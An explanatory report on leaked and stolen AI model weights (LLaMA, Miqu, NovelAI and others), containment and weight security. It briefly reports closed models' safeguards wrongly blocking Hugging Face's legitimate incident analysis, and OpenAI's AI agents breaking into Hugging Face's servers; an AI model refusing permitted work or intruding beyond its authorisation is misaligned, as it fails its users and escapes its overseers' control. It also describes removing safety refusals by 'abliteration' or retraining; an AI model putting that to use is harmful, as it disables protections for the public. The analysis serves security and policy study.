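# What leaked and stolen AI model weights show about containing AI capabilities

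## What model weights are and what containing them means

A large, trained AI model is mostly a very big file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model turns questions into useful answers, and the finished weights hold whatever the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model, with or without the developer's permission. For that reason, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and let the public use those models only through online services. Copies of some models have still leaked. Meta's language model LLaMA spread across the internet in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral followed in 2024 under the name Miqu.

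The American research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect model weights, defines them as all the parameters that a model learns from its training data. It focused on the weights rather than the data or source code because they are the product of the whole expensive training process. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 750 words. Someone who obtains the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model.

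A copy of the weights works as well as the original because it contains the same numbers. The developer still has its own file, so nothing goes missing that might alert anyone. But the weights of the largest models run to terabytes, and RAND expects a transfer that big to be easier to notice or block than the theft of a few documents.

Publication is irreversible for the same reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to write, points out that websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down. This hinders casual users but does little to stop motivated ones, who can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also can no longer repair every copy. A fix to a closed model, one whose weights stay with the developer and its hosts, reaches every user at once, but people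 with their own copies of a model install a fix only if they want to.

### What a holder needs and what a holder escapes

To run a model, someone who has its weights also needs its architecture, which is the plan for how the computer combines the numbers, and hardware to run it on. The architecture is the lesser obstacle. RAND considers it harder to keep secret than the weights because many more employees have to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and an outsider may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

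Hardware is a more serious obstacle, since a file of several terabytes needs a rack of specialised processors to run. But people can rent such machines, and some hijack them. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, describes criminal and state-linked groups that break into companies' cloud servers, install their own AI models and leave the companies to pay for the computing. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, attributed one such case to a Chinese cyberespionage group. The need for hardware probably stops a lone amateur from running a very large model, but it seems unlikely to stop an organised gang for long or to slow a state much.

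Someone who holds a model's weights can run it without the developer's supervision. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives an example of such supervision: Anthropic found people using its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned their accounts and reported them. Anthropic could do this because every request to Claude passes through systems it oversees. When a person runs a model on their own machines, the developer sees none of the requests and has no account to ban.

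The holder can also remove a model's refusals. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a nerve agent, but the holder can retrain the model on harmful examples or undo the safety training directly. One popular method is called "abliteration". Searching for that term on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, returns more than 8,000 models, and Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

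Closed models do not refuse reliably either. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, even though developers have made them more robust. But an attacker using a closed service is monitored and may lose access partway through, while someone with a copy of the weights can keep trying for months.

Honest users gain from the same freedoms. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff instead used GLM 5.2, a model with published weights. They ran it on their own machines, so no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company.

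### Closed, gated and open

Developers hold weights in three ways, which differ in who ends up with a copy.

The public does not have the weights of a closed model. Users type into an app or connect their own software to the developer's service, and some developers let customers adjust a model to their needs without giving them the weights. Still, developers rarely keep only one copy in one place. RAND's urgent recommendations in 2024 included gathering all copies on a limited number of monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. RAND found that the leading companies had not yet fully carried out its list.

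Outside hosts add to the number of places where weights are stored. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that intruders broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026. The second time, they got in through another firm's cloud, where Fireworks kept some of its machines. A business that had entrusted a model to Fireworks was therefore also relying on that firm's security.

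In a gated release, the developer sends copies of the weights to approved outsiders, usually researchers, on condition that they do not pass them on. Meta released the first LLaMA this way. Each recipient then has the complete file, and only their promise and the fear of getting caught keep it from spreading further. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each one has a 1% chance of letting the weights out, independently of the others. With ten recipients, the chance that no copy leaks is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. With a hundred it is about 37%, and with a thousand it is practically zero.

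An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Open weights differ from open source because most of these developers withhold their training data and training code, so outsiders can run and modify the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

### Leak, theft, intrusion and distillation

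Headlines about hackers and AI companies cover several different events. Anyone who wants to count how often weights escape has to separate them.

- A leak is the unauthorised publication or passing on of weights by someone whom the developer had given access to them. LLaMA in 2023 is the standard example.
- A weight theft is the copying of weights by someone with no right to take them, whether an outside hacker or an employee. The breaches at Fireworks may include one, since the intruders reached unfinished models belonging to some of its customers.
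- An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a company's systems, and it may miss the weights altogether. Hackers who got into Microsoft's email systems, for instance, gained entry to a leading AI company without any sign that they took a model.
- Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs, which copies some abilities and leaves the weights where they are. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), three American security agencies, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

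The example of theft is the weakest of these. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Fireworks incident came later. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice, lists unfinished weights among the data that the intruders accessed. However, access does not show that they obtained a complete copy, and an unfinished customer model is much less valuable than the weights of a leading model.

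A leak that ends in publication makes the model available to everyone, while a theft may give it to only one more party. Thefts are also harder to count than leaks, because a foreign intelligence service that had stolen a model would have every reason to keep the theft secret.

Distillation produces a different model, which the copier still has to train and which may match the original in some skills and fall short in others. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the agencies accuse six firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, and say that this shortened the firms' development times considerably. Some requests went through the developers' own interfaces and some through cloud providers or third-party services that disguise who the user is. The firms also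 used a grey market of proxies to get around the American companies' regional restrictions. Because the firms collected the models' answers rather than their weights, better security for the weights would not have prevented this.

Criminals also steal access to models, which is easy to confuse with stealing the models themselves. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes "LLMjacking", in which hackers take over a company's account with an AI provider and resell access to it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. But the thieves don't have the weights, and their access ends when the victim or the provider cancels the stolen credentials.

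### Containment: from whom, for how long, for which capability

Containment means keeping a given capability from a given group for a given time. Any claim about containment needs to include all three, so the question of whether AI companies can "contain" their models is too vague to answer.

The same weights can be contained against one group but not another. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Suppose a developer that serves a closed model over the internet fully keeps this commitment. Its weights may still be vulnerable to a state. RAND's scale of security levels runs from resisting amateurs to resisting the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach the top level for an internet-connected model, and that the necessary measures might take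 around five years. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still cite research that AI data centres may be unable to withstand such attackers. The developer's containment would therefore hold against the criminals but may well fail against a state.

Keeping one model's weights secret delays public access to its capabilities but does not stop others from building a model as good. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. On that estimate, even if a developer guards its weights perfectly, anyone will be able to download a model of similar general ability some months later. The gap is an average over many tests and may be wider or narrower for any particular skill. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 trails the top closed models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch.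 How useful the delay is depends on what people do with it. Ten months would help more with fixing security holes in software than with building up stocks of a new vaccine, which takes longer.

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities, but a developer can try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model before publishing the weights. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data worked ten times better against later tampering than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful knowledge. OpenAI reported that even when its own staff retrained its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful purposes, the models did not reach its thresholds for high capability. OpenAI was testing its own product, and Bengio and colleagues warn that such tests remain hard to do reliably. If the result holds up, publishing the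 gpt-oss weights did not give the public the capability that worried OpenAI.

These distinctions bear on a dispute about what to do with dangerous capabilities. One camp wants to keep them in few hands by restricting who can get the weights, the chips or the full service, an approach called nonproliferation, after the term in nuclear policy. The other camp expects the capabilities to spread regardless and puts its hopes in resilience, which Bengio and colleagues define as society's ability to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms". Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping offline backups that survive a cyberattack. The two approaches are compatible in principle but conflict over open weights. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders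 need AI as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite "at least as likely". Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence of how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI. The record of leaks and thefts matters to both camps because it indicates how long restrictions can delay the spread of capabilities while defences are built, and because some people argue that there is no point in restricting anyone else if a determined state can steal the weights anyway.

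## Weights passed on by people who were given access

The two best-known leaks each began when a developer shared its weights with outsiders. Meta sent LLaMA to thousands of researchers in 2023, and Mistral gave an early model to a handful of customers. In both cases someone given access passed the files on, and soon anyone could download them.

### A gate that held for a week

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes the announcement, which promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. Recipients had to accept a licence that allowed research but not commercial use. The New York Times (2023) reports that Meta released the models to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had over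 100,000 requests.

Applicants filled in an online form, and each person Meta approved got a link to download the weights. Any of these four thousand people could pass the file on. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 98%.

On 3 March a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a torrent of the models in a thread where people tried out role-playing chatbots. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so there is no central server for a company to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the poster's name as "llamanon" and dates the post a day earlier than other accounts do.

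Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The proposal, or "pull request", was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and would put the torrent link next to Meta's application form, apparently to mock the idea of applying. A second pull request offered a torrent of another set of the weights.

Meta would not say whether the files were genuine, acknowledging only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the files with the official version and that they matched (*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*).

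Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), published a transcript of his interview with The Verge, in which he said the LLaMA torrent contained the leaker's own download link from Meta. He found the link in a file that had already arrived while he waited for the rest of the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours to download. The link still worked, so he downloaded LLaMA directly from Facebook's servers and told everyone about the link.

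Meta shut the link off within about two hours. Presser spent 90 minutes copying all the files to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads. Download charges usually deter volunteers from sharing very large files, since a popular model can cost its host thousands of dollars. On his download page, posted under the name shawwn, he lists the four models at 235 gigabytes in total and says his script fetched them all in under two hours. He assumed that thousands of people used it, though he had no count.

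Meta could shut off only one source of the leaked files by itself, the link on Facebook's server, and doing so gained it less than a night of delay. The link could also be traced to the leaker. Presser doubted that the leaker worked at Meta, and he thought the company could identify them just by searching its list of links. According to Analytics India Magazine, Meta had taken no visible action in the first few days.

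### What the takedown requests achieved

Meta sent copyright takedown requests to the sites where users had put the model, and Hugging Face was among the first to respond. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero wrote that Meta considered one user's LLaMA project an unauthorised distribution, and asked both sides to explain themselves in public. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, warned users not to upload LLaMA's weights.

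On 20 March Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's repository (project folder), which held a short script for downloading the weights. Other users had made so many copies of the repository that GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories. The weights themselves were stored elsewhere, and the torrent did not depend on GitHub.

GitHub restored the removed material after the affected user objected that copyright did not cover it, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarised a report by Business Insider. Meta does not appear to have taken the matter further, so the episode did not settle whether a company can own the copyright in a set of numbers that a computer produced. Pressing the claim would have been awkward for Meta, because it was also defending its use of other people's copyrighted works to train its models.

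The requests had more effect on people who wanted to stay on good terms with Meta. Researchers at Stanford University had created Alpaca by adapting LLaMA to follow instructions. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the researchers held back their adapted weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Presser, who was willing to break the company's rules himself, warned that anyone who charged for a service built on LLaMA should expect a call from Facebook's lawyers.

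4chan users kept posting customised versions of LLaMA and screenshots of conversations with them after Meta asked for the download link to be removed, according to GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology. Meta's legal threats therefore probably helped contain LLaMA among universities and businesses, which are easy to identify, but they did very little to stop anonymous hobbyists. There is no reason to think they would have hindered a criminal or a foreign government.

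### From a raw file to a chatbot on a laptop

In the first days after the leak, it seemed that hardware might keep most people from using LLaMA. Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" and that most people did not own machines that could run the largest version.

Volunteers soon reduced those demands, mainly through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Meta's files used about two bytes per weight, so the 65-billion-weight version took up some 130 gigabytes, too much for any single processor of the time. At one byte per weight, it takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with up to 80 gigabytes of memory. By 5 March, two days after the torrent appeared, a user of the forum Hacker News was running it that way on an A100 rented for $1.50 an hour.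 Rounding the weights makes the model somewhat less accurate, but this user thought its output was at least as good as that of OpenAI's GPT-3.

The smaller versions could run on people's own computers. Analytics India Magazine reports that over the same weekend people got LLaMA running on an RTX 3060, a graphics card for video games, and got the 7-billion-parameter version running on an ordinary desktop processor, where it produced several words a second. The programmer Simon Willison soon ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook.

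Good output took slightly longer. Many early users found LLaMA's answers poor, and Presser traced the problem to the settings in Meta's sample code, which made the model's word choice too random and did nothing to prevent repetition. He published better settings on 7 March. Someone who has the weights may still lack the developer's know-how, but here one experienced volunteer supplied what was missing within four days.

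A bigger remaining gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT was that LLaMA only continued whatever text a user typed, whereas ChatGPT had further training that taught it to answer questions. Presser expected hobbyists to have their own version of ChatGPT within two years at most. A crude one, GPT4All, arrived on 29 March, less than four weeks after the leak. Willison (2023), in *29th March 2023*, described it as the easiest way to run a LLaMA-based chatbot at home. Its makers had trained LLaMA on 800,000 examples that they generated with one of OpenAI's models. Stanford had done the same for Alpaca with 52,000. The whole chatbot was a 3.9-gigabyte download that ran on Windows, Mac or Linux.

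GPT4All combined leaked or gated weights with distillation. The weights supplied general ability that only a large company could afford to train, and the model learned to hold a conversation from answers generated by OpenAI's model. Volunteers used what Meta and OpenAI had made available to build a chatbot that people could run at home, which neither company had released.

The leak was not responsible for everything that people built on LLaMA. The Stanford team was dealing openly with Meta. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who turned the 13-billion-parameter version into a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. Users prompted BasedGPT to produce hate speech. If Ortega was telling the truth, Meta's access restrictions would not have prevented that misuse even if nobody had posted the torrent.

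### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee for technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), the senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had protected the model so lightly that it "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting researchers use LLaMA on Meta's own machines instead of giving them copies.

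The obvious alternative, raised in that last question, is to let researchers query a model through an online service. They can learn a good deal about it this way, but they cannot inspect its weights or retrain it freely, and Meta had said that limited access was hindering work on bias and false answers. The senators accepted that open access has such benefits and also helps small firms compete with large ones.

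In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 with weights that anyone could download and, within limits, use commercially. Biderman had worried that the leak would make companies less willing to share their models with academics, but Meta, at least, became more willing.

The leak may have partly caused the change, since it won LLaMA many enthusiastic developers and left Meta with less to protect. Some people think it was the cause, and one Hugging Face user later wrote that Llama 2 "wouldn't exist" without it. But Meta was already leaning towards openness. According to The New York Times, Zuckerberg had heard an internal warning, apparently before LLaMA came out, that an open-source approach could draw regulators' attention. Within days of the leak, Meta said it would not discontinue its open research, as Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) noted.

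### The wave of spam that people predicted

When news of the LLaMA leak broke, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote: "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." (Phishing means tricking people into giving away passwords or money, usually by email.) CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public and judged it well able to produce spam and disinformation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more generally that, since nobody knew everything these models could do, each additional release meant "rolling the dice on someone discovering a genuinely dangerous feature".

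Others were calmer. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, yet there did not seem to be any documented cases. They did not count students cheating or websites filling up with machine-written text, because the people responsible did not intend harm. Presser recalled that OpenAI's GPT-2 had caused similar alarm in 2019 and that four years later nobody cared about it.

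The misuse documented by the summer was minor compared with Ladish's prediction. GNET described 4chan users who adapted LLaMA and other tools to produce xenophobic text. Some boasted of getting past LLaMA's safety features, although the senators thought it had hardly any. The senators' own examples were that people had used LLaMA to write profiles and hold conversations on the dating app Tinder, and that Stanford had taken down its public demonstration of Alpaca because of false and troubling answers. They also had LLaMA write a message in which a supposed son in trouble asked for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. This showed that LLaMA would help with a fraud, but the senators did not cite any fraud that someone had committed with it.

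None of this evidence measures how much LLaMA was used for spam or phishing. The senators and Ladish's critics gave no figures, and Kapoor and Narayanan were writing within days of the leak, so the cases they failed to find would have come from earlier models. LLaMA's share of the world's phishing is hard to measure because a model on a private computer leaves no record with the developer, and a fraudulent email looks much the same whether LLaMA, ChatGPT or a person wrote it. Meta was better placed than most to try, because it runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where many scams take place. The senators asked what it had done to track the use of LLaMA in fraud and spam on those platforms.

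The lack of a visible wave of misuse is therefore some evidence against the most alarming forecast, since a large one would have been hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence about smaller harms. It also doesn't show how much restricting access to LLaMA helped, because spammers could use ChatGPT instead. The senators' letter cites misuse of ChatGPT for malware, phishing and financial fraud. LLaMA was also a weak model by today's standards, so the lack of much visible damage from its leak gives no assurance about a model that can find and exploit security holes on its own.

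### Miqu, a customer's copy

On or about 28 January 2024, almost eleven months after the LLaMA leak, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. VentureBeat reports that an anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it the same day. People who tried the model found it surprisingly good and began to guess who had made it.

Users had a few clues to Miqu's origin. Chat models expect their input in a particular layout, and Miqu's description gave the same layout that Mistral's models used. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at the bank JPMorgan Chase, asked whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". Some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model as a stunt, because the company liked to release models by posting only a torrent link. Others blamed a rogue employee or customer.

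Within days, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. He said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". Mistral had made it by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly offer its first customers something, and had finished the main training the previous September, on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B.

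Mistral gave its weights to only a few selected customers, while Meta gave its weights to 4,000 researchers, yet Mistral's still leaked. When a developer approves a company, it is trusting everyone there who can reach the weights. Even a short list of recipients can therefore give access to many more people, most of whom the developer has never met.

Copies soon spread beyond the first upload. A user with the handle 152334H converted the compressed files back into a standard full-size format. The conversion could not restore the digits lost in compression, but Labonne thought the result was good, and it was easier for other people to build on. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and Miqu had 80. wolfram made one of the stranger versions, described in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, by stacking three overlapping blocks of 40 layers into a new model with 120 layers and 103 billion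 weights. wolfram also offered a version with 120 billion weights and a merger of Miqu with another model, lzlv. Others then compressed the 103-billion-weight model to fit smaller machines.

wolfram's description carries a warning that the model contains leaked weights and that nobody should use it. It goes straight on to "But seriously" and argues that nobody can own the copyright in weights that a machine produced. Presser's side had won the dispute with Meta on GitHub with much the same claim, although no court had ruled on it.

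### Watermarks and Mistral's mild response

A watermark in a model's weights is a hidden mark that the owner can look for later. The owner might change some of the weights in a secret pattern, too slightly to affect the model's answers, or train the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the owner can trace a leaked file to the customer who received it. Mensch did not say what kind of watermark Mistral used. He may have identified the customer from it, since he knew within days whose employee was responsible.

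A watermark does not stop anyone from copying or running a model, and it helps only once the owner obtains the leaked copy. If the employee had sold Miqu privately to one buyer, Mistral would have had no file to check and might never have known about the leak. A mark that identifies a customer does not identify the person who copied the model unless the customer keeps good records. Heavy retraining or merging may also make the mark harder to read.

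A watermark can deter recipients from leaking a model. Meta had something similar in its download links, and LLaMA's leaker failed to remove the link from the torrent. Anyone more careful could have deleted that file in seconds, whereas a mark inside the weights is much harder to find and remove. But a mark only deters someone who knows about it and expects to be punished for leaking. Mensch's response gave the next customer's employees little to fear. He named neither the employee nor the customer, and he joked in a comment on the Hugging Face upload that its poster "might consider attribution".

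Mistral did not explain why it reacted so calmly, but it probably had several reasons. The model was old, and the company had better ones. Mistral had also built its reputation partly on giving weights away, so threatening the same enthusiasts with legal action would have lost it goodwill. The leak was also decent publicity. Mensch ended his confirmation with "stay tuned!", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* took his remarks as a sign that Mistral would soon match GPT-4.

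A takedown would probably have failed anyway. When a Hugging Face user called for Miqu's removal out of respect for Mistral, in a thread titled *Ethical issue(s)*, others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. One told the user to report his ethical considerations "to my download folder". Meta had tried to have copies of a newer model taken down a year earlier, with little success.

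### Leaks shortly before a planned release

Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the British company Stability AI, also leaked before its release date, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. The model reportedly appeared on 4chan in August 2022, and users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The entry is based on a single news article, so the details are uncertain.

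This leak provides little evidence about containment because Stability had already decided to release the weights and published them that same month. The leak made them available slightly earlier, and the people who made the fakes could have made them with the same software after the official release. Stability also had little reason to spend money guarding a file it was about to publish. Anyone who counts this case as a failure to protect weights will overestimate how often developers lose weights they are trying to keep.

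The early copies still did some harm to the people in those images. Preventing the leak would have protected them only until release day. Protecting them for longer would have required Stability not to publish a model that could make such pictures.

### How the leaked models compared with the best closed ones

LLaMA came closest to the best closed models of its time, at least on test scores. Miqu ranked second to a closed model that had been out for ten months. Stable Diffusion is hard to rank because it has been compared with its main closed rival more on popularity than on test scores.

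| Leaked model | Leading closed models at the time | How the leaked model compared |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Google's PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT | Ahead of GPT-3 on all of 20 tasks and of PaLM on all but two (*Runaway LLaMA*), but without ChatGPT's training in conversation |
| Miqu, January 2024 | GPT-4 | Behind only GPT-4 on one test and, on most tests, level with or ahead of Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model (The Decoder) |
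| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | OpenAI's DALL-E 2 | Popular enough to catch OpenAI off guard (The Verge) |

The scores that put LLaMA at the top came from Meta's own paper. They covered raw models, so they do not show how useful LLaMA was to someone with a question. They were also soon out of date, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eleven days after the torrent appeared, and the best closed model was again well ahead of anything the public could download.

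Miqu's second place came from EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model understands emotions in dialogue. VentureBeat noted that GPT-4 remained the strongest model on most tests, so the leak did not give the public a model as capable as the one OpenAI was selling. Miqu beat Mistral Medium, one of the company's closed models, on some tests, so the leak may have taken a little business from Mistral.

How the developers had treated these models matters more than the scores. Meta had offered LLaMA to researchers around the world, Mistral had passed its model around "quite openly", and Stability was about to publish its own. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept their newest models closed, as Vice pointed out at the time of the LLaMA leak, and none of the three leaks exposed a model under that kind of protection. The leaks are good evidence that gated release fails easily, and permanently once the files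 are public. But somebody can get a closed model's weights only by breaking in or by already working for the developer or one of its hosts.

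## Thefts and intrusions at AI companies

In October 2022, five months before LLaMA appeared on 4chan, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small American company that sells AI-generated stories and images by subscription. Copies of its image model soon spread widely online. LLaMA and Miqu leaked through people the developers had trusted with a copy, but NovelAI had kept its model closed, and outsiders seem to have taken the file themselves.

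### What happened at NovelAI

NovelAI opened its image service on 3 October. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) explain in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* that the company had retrained Stable Diffusion on anime pictures it had worked hard to collect. Subscribers paid $10 to $25 a month. On 6 October, they write, hackers attacked NovelAI's server and released both the model and its training code. Anyone could then download the files and make the same kind of pictures at home for almost nothing.

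Zhang and colleagues were studying an art market and did not investigate the break-in. NovelAI's own statements are better evidence, although its public announcement was vague about what the intruders took. According to *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the company reported a breach involving proprietary software and source code. Proprietary software could include weights, but NovelAI did not mention them.

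The company was more specific when it asked websites to remove copies. A Hugging Face thread titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* reproduces two complaints that NovelAI sent to Google on 12 November. The complaints are about two users of Colab, a service that runs people's code on Google's machines and would have let them use the model without a powerful graphics card. The two users allegedly distributed "leaked checkpoint" files. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, so if the complaints are genuine, NovelAI was saying that its weights had got out. The thread is a poor source, because an anonymous user pasted the complaints and other users called it spam. But it gives the numbers under which Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests, holds the originals.

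Firmer evidence comes from a takedown notice by Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, which GitHub (2022) published in a file dated 30 November. Anlatan wrote that it had now caught the same user twice "distributing our model and development code". The user's project contained a copy of NovelAI's internal server code and links for downloading the leaked software. Anlatan also listed 23 copies of the project that other people had made. The project's name included "lowvram", which suggests a version for graphics cards with little memory, so volunteers were probably reducing the hardware requirements, as they later did with LLaMA.

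A takedown notice is one side's claim, but the signer must swear to its accuracy under penalty of perjury. This one mentions the model as well as the code.

Users could also check the files by trying to reproduce a picture that NovelAI's service had made of Asuka, a character from the series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. They called this the "Hello Asuka test". An image generator starts from random noise set by a number called the seed, so two copies with the same weights should draw nearly the same picture when given the same description, seed and settings. A close match is hard to explain unless the weights are the same or very similar.

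Analytics India Magazine reports that people passed NovelAI's model "all around the internet" and that everyone could now make images that had been reserved for paying users. The company's notices and the behaviour of the files leave little doubt that intruders took the weights.

NovelAI had suffered a real theft, but its other accusation was weaker. It accused automatic1111, the programmer who wrote a popular free program for running Stable Diffusion, of stealing its code. Analytics India Magazine reports that the code was open source and that automatic1111 had released it before NovelAI released its own. Stability AI still distanced itself from the programmer and removed them from two online communities for Stable Diffusion users.

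NovelAI later published the weights of what it describes as its oldest anime model, for research and personal use. It does not say whether this is the model that leaked. If it is, the company released weights that it had earlier tried to remove from GitHub and Google.

### What the stolen model did to a Chinese art market

The leak gave the model to many people NovelAI's paid service had never reached. Zhang and colleagues write that policy, language and payment problems had kept people in China from using foreign image generators. The Chinese company Baidu had released its own in August 2022, though they write that China had none before that October. NovelAI's model spread quickly on Chinese social media, along with tutorials on how to run it.

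Zhang and colleagues used the leak as a natural experiment. They collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 on a Chinese website where people commission artists. Because the stolen model drew only anime, they compared the market for paintings of anime characters with the market for wallpaper images. The two had followed similar trends before the leak, so a gap that opened just afterwards was probably due to the leak.

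They report that the average price of the anime orders fell by 64%, while the number of orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%. These can't all be ordinary percentages, because a 64% fall in price and a 121% rise in orders would reduce revenue by about 20%. The figures are consistent as changes in logarithms, which economists often use and sometimes loosely call percentages. On that reading, the price fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue grew by about 75%.

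The growth came mostly from cheap personal orders, while commercial orders stayed fairly stable. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders placed after it, so newcomers with a free image generator did not displace them. Other anime models appeared during the same months, some perhaps made from the stolen one, so the study probably measures the arrival of cheap anime generation more than the effect of the stolen model alone. Even so, a theft from a small American company seems to have changed prices in a Chinese market within a few months.

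### Why an expert review counts no confirmed thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, counted no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, even though it came out more than three years after the NovelAI break-in.

This finding may be about a different kind of model. The chapter does not define theft where it gives the finding, but the surrounding discussion is about closed models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. NovelAI's model was a retrained version of one that anybody could download, and the company was little more than a year old. This explanation is only partly convincing, though, because the chapter evidently covers image generators too. It uses Midjourney, a commercial image generator, as an example of a closed model.

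The omission probably has more to do with the standard of proof. NovelAI confirmed a breach, but the claims about its model are in takedown notices, which few people read. No court seems to have ruled on the theft, and no outside investigator seems to have published a report on it. A careful reviewer could reasonably call the theft probable and leave it out of a list of confirmed cases. The case may also have been overlooked, because most research on weight theft deals with national security and NovelAI's model generates images for anime fans.

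The finding also relies only on public information. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments have classified information about threats that AI developers lack. An intelligence agency might therefore know of a theft that the victim hasn't noticed.

The finding is sound if it means that nobody has publicly shown the theft of a leading developer's weights. The broader claim that no intruder has ever taken a closed model is too strong, because the fairly well documented NovelAI case is very likely a counterexample.

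### Break-ins at larger companies

OpenAI kept its most important known intrusion quiet for more than a year. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. Two people familiar with the incident told the newspaper that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

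In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the break-in. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI. They believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The public learned of it about fifteen months later, and only because people talked to a reporter.

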